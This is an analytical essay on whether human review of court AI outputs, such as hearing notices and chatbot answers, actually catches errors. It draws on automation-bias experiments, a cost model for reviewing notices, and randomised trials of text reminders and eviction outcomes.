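A rule that requires review can do harm if the review doesn't work. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some let a person override the machine, and some required "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green concluded from the research that people can't reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies depend on.

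The first harm is that a promise of human review makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, for example, let judges consider a computer-generated risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. Green thought the court should have examined the score more closely, because judges' discretion was unlikely to correct the score's faults. Similarly, a court office might be assured that a clerk will approve every notice, and so buy software that gets 2 per cent of hearing dates wrong.

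The second harm is that blame falls on frontline staff. Managers choose the software and set the pace of work, but the clerk who clicked "approve" has to explain the wrong notice. This is a problem for the argument that full review provides accountability, which depends on a named person having read the output. A clerk required to approve 480 notices in an eight-hour day will be held responsible for errors that the schedule made likely.

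Green would still keep people involved, but an agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed human checks work, and get public approval before using it. Walter (2023) similarly recommends human overseers only where they are proven to prevent harm in the case at hand. California's duty to take reasonable steps to verify AI material does not require proof that human checks work.

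Green's critique fits some court tasks better than others. Much of the evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which a judge can't look up the way a clerk can look up a hearing date. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, makes a related distinction between narrow tools and general-purpose AI. It accepts that people can oversee narrow tools, because they only have to decide whether the output makes sense in context. But it argues that when general-purpose AI takes over the analysis itself, proper oversight uses up the time the AI was supposed to save. Filling in the date on a notice is clearly a narrow task, while a chatbot's account of a tenant's options is closer to the general kind.

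Early experiments may also have exaggerated the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who earned more by working fast and had no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker in studies where experts did tasks close to their real jobs, including all four that found no bias. However, more recent medical trials have found experts deferring to wrong advice on familiar tasks.

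### Officials who did and didn't defer

Experiments on public-sector decisions began before language models were common. In an early experiment, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told it came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. The researchers found no automation bias. In a follow-up, participants were more inclined to accept a low rating when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the rating came from a person or an algorithm.

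Green's own review includes officials who resisted the software. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors. American judges have often overridden algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant, but Green reports that their changes usually made outcomes worse. London police trusted their software too much, judging facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. Reviewers who distrust software won't necessarily catch its errors, because they may overrule it in the wrong cases.

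In a later experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany received AI advice while making hiring and lending decisions. They followed the advice just as readily when the system had not been designed to be fair, according to EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team. Discrimination in a single application is harder to spot, though, than a wrong date in a single notice.

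### Default judgments in Los Angeles

The experiment closest to court work concerns default judgments in debt cases. Staff at the Los Angeles court review up to 30,000 requests for these judgments a year, with about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first audited this review. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects that should have prevented a judgment, such as a claim filed too late. The court had rejected none of them on those grounds.

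The researchers then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each of them 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. One randomly chosen group worked alone. The other saw a language model's recommendation on each requirement, with the relevant quotes and tables highlighted in the case file. The assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9 per cent less time. The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts of defects caught:

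| Defect | Caught by students alone | Caught by students with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Should have prevented judgment | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Should have reduced the amount | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Needed an amended complaint | 38 of 44 | 39 of 44 |

Only the middle row shows a large gain. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. Students working alone were right 41 per cent of the time when they rejected a case over the date of the last payment or the time limit for suing, compared with 57 per cent for students using AI.

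Students also caught most of the AI's own mistakes, though they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted students got right. This result is the best answer to the claim that proper oversight uses up the time AI saves. Checking a highlighted payment date takes seconds, much less time than finding it in 55 pages.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbot suggestions on nonprofit caseworkers who help people claim food stamps and other benefits. The trial had 125 participants, according to Nava, which developed the chatbot. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot made caseworkers 40 per cent more accurate on average, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. That is good evidence for giving staff such a tool. But the average gain doesn't show how often caseworkers rejected a wrong suggestion,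 which a court would need to know before relying on staff to catch errors.

### When the advice is wrong

Medical researchers have measured this more directly by planting errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

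Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six cases. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, it was about 28 points on each.

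Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied the effect of citations. They had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them a language model's answers with sources. The physicians judged whether the sources supported each answer and could then change their own. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

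But in some cases the physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. Physicians who saw no support for the model in the citations kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 such cases, while those who thought a citation supported the model kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supportive citations at random, so the physicians who saw support may have been less sure to begin with. Still, a reviewer would face much the same problem on the tenant's Monday evening, when the outdated docket supports the chatbot's wrong answer.

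People also miss errors outside of experiments. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) describes journalists who used an AI tool to make short news videos. An editor found 15 major errors in the videos, 11 of which came from the tool. The study doesn't report how many AI errors the journalists caught, so the catch rate is unknown.

### A thousand notices a day

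Suppose a court issues 1,000 notices a day and 2 per cent, or 20, are wrong. Reviewers who catch 60 per cent of the errors stop 12, and the other 8 go out. The Los Angeles students caught 11 of 18 defects of one type without help, so 60 per cent is a reasonable guess for illustration. The other catch rates in this table are also assumptions.

| Time per notice | Catch rate | Staff hours a day | Wrong notices stopped | Wrong notices sent |
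|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 30 per cent | 4.2 | 6 | 14 |
| 1 minute | 60 per cent | 16.7 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 minutes | 75 per cent | 33.3 | 15 | 5 |
| 4 minutes | 90 per cent | 66.7 | 18 | 2 |

When staff spend 15 seconds on each notice, they catch one error for every 42 minutes of work. Raising the review time from two minutes to four catches only three more errors, and each takes about 11 more hours of staff time. At $24 an hour, that is $267 per error. If a default costs a tenant $6,000, the extra time is worth paying for only if at least one in 22 of those wrong notices would have led to a default.

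Reviewers also raise false alarms. If they query 2 per cent of the 980 correct notices, they will send back about 20 of them along with the 12 incorrect ones, and somebody has to look into all 32.

The table is also based on the assumption that more time always helps, which isn't true if the docket is wrong. Suppose 8 of the 20 errors arise because a judge moved a hearing and nobody entered the order in the docket. A reviewer who compares notices with the docket can't find those 8, however long they look. The highest possible catch rate is then 60 per cent, and a court that paid for four minutes per notice would waste most of the money.

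In that case, the court should spend some of the review hours on updating the docket. Reviewing every notice for one minute stops about 0.7 errors per staff hour. A clerk who spends eight hours entering judges' orders before the notices go out would need to prevent six errors to do better. That seems achievable, since orders entered late cause eight errors a day. Entering them earlier would also correct the answers people get from the chatbot and the phone line.

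The court could also review fewer notices more carefully. The same 16.7 hours would allow four minutes each for 250 notices, such as those for hearings that a judge has recently moved. If reviewers have the signed orders and catch 90 per cent of the errors in that group, they will stop more errors than full review does, as long as the group contains at least 14 of the 20 errors.

Random sampling is worse at stopping errors. Checking 150 notices takes 2.5 hours and stops about 2 errors a day, so 18 go out. Sampling is useful mainly for finding causes. Suppose that 10 of the daily errors come from a template that prints the wrong courtroom. The sample will contain one or two of these a day, so staff should notice the pattern within a week and fix the template. If a clerk also spends eight hours a day entering late orders, which prevents six errors, only about 4 wrong notices a day will go out,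 and the two tasks together will take 10.5 staff hours a day.

That is fewer than the 8 wrong notices that get through full review at one minute each, but the court will have sent about 50 more wrong notices during the first week than it would have under full review. It would need around 13 working days to make up for them. A court that reviews everything can also fix the template if someone collects the reviewers' corrections and looks for patterns.

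### What helps reviewers find errors

Highlighted quotes from the source helped the Los Angeles students, but citations misled some of the physicians. This is probably because a case file either contains a payment date or doesn't, whereas a medical source can be relevant to an answer without proving it. A hearing date is more like a payment date, so a review screen should show the judge's signed order, rather than the docket, beside the notice.

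Reviewers need a different display to catch omissions, because they can't see what a summary leaves out. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes one that points them to missing facts as well as unsupported claims.

Court staff may like a new review display that doesn't make them more accurate, and a court that relied on their preference would probably buy it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of people checking AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Participants missed small but important errors in a long log of the agent's actions. With a redesigned display, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but the researchers saw no meaningful effect on accuracy.

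*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. One group also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The trial tested both cues together, so either may have produced most of the improvement. A simple program that compares the date on a hearing notice with the date in the order would cost less than running three models.

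A clerk could give an independent answer by typing the hearing date from the order before seeing the notice, and software could compare the two dates. Physicians in the dermatology study also answered first, and some still gave up correct answers. The software should therefore hold the notice until someone resolves any mismatch, rather than just asking the clerk to reconsider.

Double entry gives up some of the time that automation saves. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most people asked to oversee an AI that marked students' tests started marking all the tests themselves. They later suggested concentrating on groups such as students with no points or those the AI had failed. Courts could likewise reserve double entry for eviction hearing notices and others where a wrong date does the most harm.

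*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) put errors into AI-written plans to see whether people would find them. A court could do the same by planting five false notices a day, as long as the software keeps them from reaching the public. If reviewers caught 12 of the first 20, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. After 20 working days the court would have planted 100, and if reviewers caught 60 of them, the range would narrow to roughly 50 to 70 per cent.

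Planted errors might also keep clerks alert, but adding five in 1,000 barely changes how often clerks see an error. They are more useful for helping managers check whether the pace of work is too fast. If managers instead use the results to discipline individual clerks, they will be shifting blame downwards in the way Green describes.

The Los Angeles figures suggest that reviewers catch more errors when they have more time per case. Court staff with four minutes per case rejected none of the six worst requests in the audit, while unassisted students with up to ten minutes caught 8 of 11 comparable defects. But the students also had a checklist and knew they were taking part in a study, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time. A court could test that effect by planting errors on days with different case quotas.

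### From the laboratory to the clerk's office

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of human oversight use artificial checking tasks. Researchers know much less about how people check AI outputs in their jobs. Comparing two dates is far easier than diagnosing a disease, so clerks who have the right record to check against probably catch a larger share of errors than physicians do.

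Errors were unusually common in the medical experiments. Nearly a third of the later suggestions shown to radiologists were wrong, and half of the cases in the Pakistan trial had planted errors. Participants reviewed between 6 and 50 cases, whereas a clerk may check hundreds of notices a day and find only a few mistakes. Clerks' attention may therefore fade in ways that these experiments couldn't detect.

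Staff also differ from the participants in experience and motivation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability. A clerk whose name is on a notice has more reason to read it than an anonymous crowd worker does. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior staff and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, which is a concern for a court with many new employees, like Orange County's.

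The Los Angeles audit avoids some of these problems because it covers real staff and real cases. Its results on hurried review are discouraging, but the staff had to check a dozen requirements in long, partly scanned files. A clerk who only has to check one date against the judge's order on the screen has a much better chance of catching an error.

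## What delayed or withheld information costs

Checking answers takes time, even for a clerk who catches every error. If a tenant has a hearing on Tuesday and the court holds back its answer to the tenant's question until Wednesday so that someone can check it, the answer arrives too late for the hearing. A court that counts only its wrong answers will overlook this harm, because an auditor has nothing to review when a person got no answer.

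Tenants who miss an eviction hearing nearly always lose. Bi (2025), in *Essays in Housing and Urban Economics*, found that 99 per cent of Philadelphia tenants who did not appear ended up legally obliged to move out.

Comparing these tenants with those who appeared could mislead, because people with stronger cases may be more eager to attend. Bi used a feature of the Philadelphia court that caused some late-arriving tenants, more or less at random, to have their cases resolved in court. Appearing made them 23 percentage points less likely to face formal eviction and gave them 15 more days in the home after the judgment. Tenants who stayed away had an average of 21 days. Appearing did not change what tenants owed.

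### Reminders in New York City and Santa Clara County

The best evidence on the value of timely information comes from randomised trials of text reminders. Fishbane et al. (2020), in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, studied people in New York City with a summons for a minor offence, such as disorderly conduct. About 11 per cent of them, or 23,243 people, had given the police a phone number. The researchers randomly assigned these people to receive either no texts or one of three sets of texts, sent seven days, three days and one day before the court date.

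Every text gave the date and place of the court appearance. One set added that missing court could lead to arrest, another suggested making a plan, such as setting an alarm, and the third did both. Without texts, 37.9 per cent of people missed court. The texts reduced this by 8 percentage points on average, and the set that did both reduced it by 9.9 points.

Missing a court date for one of these summonses leads to an arrest warrant, so fewer missed dates also meant fewer warrants. The researchers estimated that the city avoided at least 30,000 warrants over about three years. That estimate also includes the effect of a redesigned summons form, which moved the court date and place to the top.

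*Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of text reminders in Santa Clara County, California. The trial included 5,709 clients of the public defender, the office that represents people who cannot afford a lawyer. About half received texts on the same schedule as in New York, asking them to reply "YES" to confirm. Those who had not confirmed by the day before their court date received a warning about arrest and their lawyer's phone number.

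In the experiment, 12.1 per cent of clients without reminders missed their first court date and had a judge issue a warrant, compared with 9.7 per cent of those with reminders. The share who went to jail over a missed date during the experiment was 6.6 per cent without reminders and 5.2 per cent with them. All these clients had a lawyer they could ask, so reminders can help even people who have another source of information.

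### Trials that found little or no effect

Other trials had weaker results. Owens and Sloan (2022, *Can Text Messages Reduce Incarceration in Rural and Vulnerable Populations?*) sent defendants in rural Shasta County, California, one text three days before court. Chivers and Barnes (2018, *Sorry, Wrong Number*) tested a text sent the day before court in Hampshire and the Isle of Wight, England. CrimeSolutions, a US government database of research, summarises a trial by Cumberbatch and Barnes with victims and witnesses in Staffordshire, England. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues list another trial by Lowenkamp, Holsinger and Dierks.

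| People in the trial | Missed court without texts | Missed court with texts |
|---|---|---|
| 10,228 defendants (Lowenkamp, Holsinger and Dierks) | 13 per cent | About 11 per cent |
| 1,096 housed defendants, Shasta County | 49.5 per cent | 44.2 per cent |
| 363 defendants who were probably homeless, Shasta County | 86.5 per cent | 87.7 per cent |
| 946 defendants, Hampshire and the Isle of Wight (warrants issued) | 22.5 per cent | 24.3 per cent |
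| Victims and witnesses, Staffordshire | 22.2 per cent | 24.5 per cent |

None of these differences is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but some of the trials were too small to detect a modest benefit. Owens and Sloan calculated that they could reliably detect an effect on housed defendants only if it was at least about 9 points, which is larger than New York's average.

Bad phone records also weakened the Shasta trial. Only 55 per cent of texts to housed defendants and 35 per cent of texts to homeless defendants got through, and some reached the wrong person. Allowing for the failed texts, Owens and Sloan estimated that a delivered text cut missed court dates among housed defendants by 9.5 percentage points, though this estimate is uncertain too. They found no such benefit for homeless defendants, who may have had problems that a text could not solve.

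### Adding a clerk to the texts

In *Tripping through Hoops*, Emanuel and Ho (2022) tested automated reminders with a county court that hears traffic, municipal and misdemeanor cases. Of 31,372 defendants, half received no reminders, a quarter received reminders, and a quarter received the same reminders with an offer to text a clerk.

Text reminders cut missed hearings by about 40 per cent, from a base of 21 per cent, whether or not they offered help from a clerk. The share of people who rescheduled their hearings rose from a base of 3.7 per cent, by 4.1 percentage points with a clerk and 1.8 points without one. The automated texts cost 10 cents per defendant, and the version with a clerk cost 78 cents.

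The reminders also reduced warrants in the more serious cases but, unlike those in Santa Clara, had no effect on jail bookings. Police did not actively look for people with these warrants, and defendants could clear them voluntarily.

These results suit a design in which software gives out the date and refers anything more complicated to a clerk. The clerk helped people who needed to change a date but added little for those who only needed to know it.

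### Why a template is not a chatbot

People wrote the wording of all these texts in advance. In Shasta County, for example, only the date, time and courtroom department changed. Hennepin County District Court's *Using Reminders to Reduce Failure to Appear in Court* describes a similar service in Minnesota that takes hearing details from the court's case system. Its reminders supplement the formal notice.

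The New York and Santa Clara text message trials are good evidence for releasing simple facts automatically. They measured whether people came to court, so their results already count anyone who stayed away because of a wrong date in the record. The texts helped on balance despite any such errors.

A language model might answer people's questions well, but these trials provide little evidence either way because they did not test one. In Emanuel and Ho's trial, a clerk answered the questions. In Shasta County, 23 people replied to the texts, and the researchers did not respond to any of them.

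The trials also don't show that review would cause harmful delays. A clerk has plenty of time to check a reminder that goes out a week before the hearing. At $24 an hour, spending one minute checking each of three reminders would add $1.20 to Emanuel and Ho's cost of 10 cents per defendant. They needed to text about 12.5 people to prevent one missed hearing, so the cost of preventing a missed hearing would rise from $1.25 to $16.25. That is still very little compared with the cost of losing a home. The better argument against the check is that the clerk would probably compare the text with the docket it came from, and so would miss any errors in the docket.

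Pew's *Investments in Text Reminders Bring State Courts Big Gains* (2026) cites a poll in which 37 per cent of people who had missed court said they forgot, 8 per cent said they never received a notice, and 5 per cent said the information was confusing. A chatbot can help people in the last two groups if they think to ask. It can't help someone who has forgotten the hearing, so the court has to contact that person first. Arizona enrols people in text reminders automatically and reaches 90 per cent of those with eligible cases, while in Pennsylvania, where people have to sign up, only 2 per cent have done so.

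### Reminders and self-help for tenants

Most of the trials involved criminal or traffic defendants, who may respond differently from tenants. The closest match to the tenant's situation is a trial in Philadelphia. *Tenant information frictions and default judgments in eviction court* (Bi, 2026) registered a plan to randomise 4,500 eviction filings. One group of tenants would get no texts, another would get the date, time and place of the hearing, and a third would also learn about the benefits of appearing. The texts would arrive 14, 7, 3 and 1 days before the hearing.

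Preliminary results in Bi's dissertation suggest that a lack of information may explain up to 30 per cent of default judgments. Part of the drop in defaults came from landlords withdrawing cases rather than tenants coming to court.

*Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025), from the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel, describes an Arizona study in which researchers gave tenants a link to a website where they could look up their case, sign up for reminders, explore defences and fill in court forms. The link did not improve attendance or overall case outcomes. Hispanic tenants who got it were more likely to face a writ of restitution, an order that lets the landlord take back the home. The researchers suggested that some tenants had used the material to resist, and that their landlords had retaliated.

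The coalition campaigns for a right to a lawyer, so it has a reason to emphasise the failure of self-help. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that more information always helps. The results may differ because the Philadelphia texts gave tenants the date directly, while the Arizona tenants had to follow a link and search for it. Bernal and Caspi (2026), in *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*, have registered a trial in Los Angeles that will measure default judgments and may help settle the question.

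### Waiting for a person

The vast majority of US tenants facing eviction have no lawyer to ask, according to von Geldern's dissertation on Washington State. Washington gives low-income tenants a right to a lawyer, but Martin and von Geldern (2026), in *No Right to Counsel*, found that many still went through eviction without one nearly three years after the law took effect.

In a sample of 970 cases, tenants who submitted a written response to the summons were much more likely to get a lawyer. Tenants who respond may also be more determined or better informed, so the response may not be the cause. Still, a chatbot that gives only hearing dates and doesn't answer "Do I need to file a response?" could leave a Washington tenant without information that might help them get a lawyer.

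Court phone lines often close when people are free to call. The number in Shasta County's texts was open from 8:30 to noon and from 1 to 4 on weekdays, which is 32.5 hours a week, or 19 per cent of the time. Language can also be a barrier. In the Santa Clara trial, 22 per cent of clients needed a translator for Spanish or Vietnamese. The researchers could translate the reminder templates once for all these clients, whereas a phone line needs someone who speaks the language on every shift.

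Courts also lack staff. Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026) surveyed 116 judges and court staff, 59 per cent of whom reported shortages in the previous 12 months. Thomson Reuters' *U.S State Courts are cautious about GenAI* (2025) put the figure at 68 per cent in the 2025 survey. Of the 2026 respondents who reported shortages, 72 per cent expected to be short of clerks and their staff over the next year.

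Clerks and administrators said answering the public's questions was their most inefficient or labour-intensive task in moving cases along. The survey summary does not report waiting times at counters or on helplines, so it can't show how many people get an answer too late. Respondents in every role ranked data entry as the most error-prone task. If software answered simple questions about hearing dates, clerks could spend longer entering and checking the orders those answers depend on.

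### Turning to general-purpose chatbots

Some litigants already use AI that courts do not control. Almost two-thirds of the 2026 respondents had seen an increase in AI-assisted filings from self-represented litigants. These responses are court staff's impressions of filings, not a count. They don't show how many people ask ChatGPT for a hearing date, or whether they do so because the court did not answer.

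The tenant might naturally try asking a general-purpose chatbot on Monday night. If the chatbot can't search the court's docket, the best it can do is tell the tenant to contact the court. It might instead explain how postponements usually work, and the tenant could mistake that for information about Tuesday's hearing.

AI-written filings can also lengthen the wait for a person. In the survey, 35 per cent of respondents blamed AI for a rise in longer and inconsistent filings, which take staff time to sort out.

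### Monday evening or Wednesday

A wrong answer on Monday evening can be better or worse for the tenant than a correct one on Wednesday, depending on what the tenant already knows.

| Situation on Monday evening | Wrong answer that evening | Correct answer on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| The judge has postponed the hearing, but the docket still lists it for Tuesday | The tenant wastes a morning | The tenant follows the summons and wastes the same morning |
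| The judge has reversed a postponement, but the docket still shows it | The tenant stays home and may lose by default | The tenant attends, unless they had already heard about the postponement |
| Nothing has changed, but the tenant has lost the summons | The tenant may miss the hearing | The tenant may miss the hearing |

In the first situation, waiting for a correct answer gains the tenant nothing. In the second, giving no answer is safer than giving a wrong one if the tenant still trusts the summons. In the third, the docket is right, so a simple lookup would probably give the correct date on Monday, and withholding it would cause the harm. This third situation is likely to be more common than a last-minute reversal. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, courts weigh the private interest at stake, which here is the tenant's home, whether the tenant loses it through a wrong answer or a late one.

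Suppose 1,000 tenants ask about their hearings the evening before, and 30 of them have no other way to find out the time. Assume all 30 miss their hearings if nobody answers. If a chatbot answers immediately but wrongly tells 10 people to stay home, it still prevents about 20 missed hearings. But if only 5 people had no other source, the chatbot would cause at least 5 more missed hearings than silence would. A court therefore needs to know how often the chatbot is wrong and how many people rely on it alone, which it could find out by asking users whether they have their hearing notice.

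A correct answer on Wednesday still has some value, because the tenant may have time to get the case reopened before the landlord takes back the home.
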